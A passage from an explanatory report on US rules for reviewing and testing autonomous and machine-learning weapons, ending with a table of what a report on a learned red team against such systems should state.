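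Some weapons can skip the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks, but the testing rules still apply to them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders have little idea what evidence the reviewers accept.

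Test results can also go out of date. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a weapon that uses machine learning can take longer than building its next version, and that small changes in training can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. The directive requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Between full tests, an evaluator can replay saved attackers against each new version. An old attack that still works shows that the weakness remains, but if it fails, a slightly different attack might still succeed.

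More detailed rules may follow. The White House also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, though agencies may keep them classified. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the review process into law and have the Pentagon's operational test office ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon's budget request, however, would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which evaluators could use to check whether real incidents resemble the attacks they find in simulation.

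### What to report about a learned red team

To avoid the gaps that the CAGE 4 audit found in published comparisons, a report on a learned red team should state at least the following.

| What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| The target's exact version, temperature and search time | Applying the result to a later version or to different settings |
| The simulator's version and known faults, and any replay in a second simulator | Mistaking a simulator fault for a real weakness |
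| Red's permitted actions and what it could observe | Assuming that the test covered a tactic that Red could not use |
| The full payoff, including every penalty | Mistaking lost points for real damage |
| Red's contacts with the target, knowledge and computing power | Treating the result for a limited attacker as the worst case |
| Training methods, starting policies, number of runs and success rates over time | Mistaking an attacker that stopped learning for a robust target |
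| Results against targets with known or planted weaknesses | Treating a failed search as proof that no attack exists |
| Results for every attacker, including scripts | Letting a good average hide one attacker that nearly always wins |
| Number of test episodes, margin of error and whether the episodes were new | Mistaking a lucky result for a strong attacker |
| Whether the figure is a success rate, an exploitability or a gain over earlier attacks, and any game value used | Comparing numbers that measure different things |
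| How many winning episodes experts reviewed and how many they rejected | Counting impossible manoeuvres as successful attacks |
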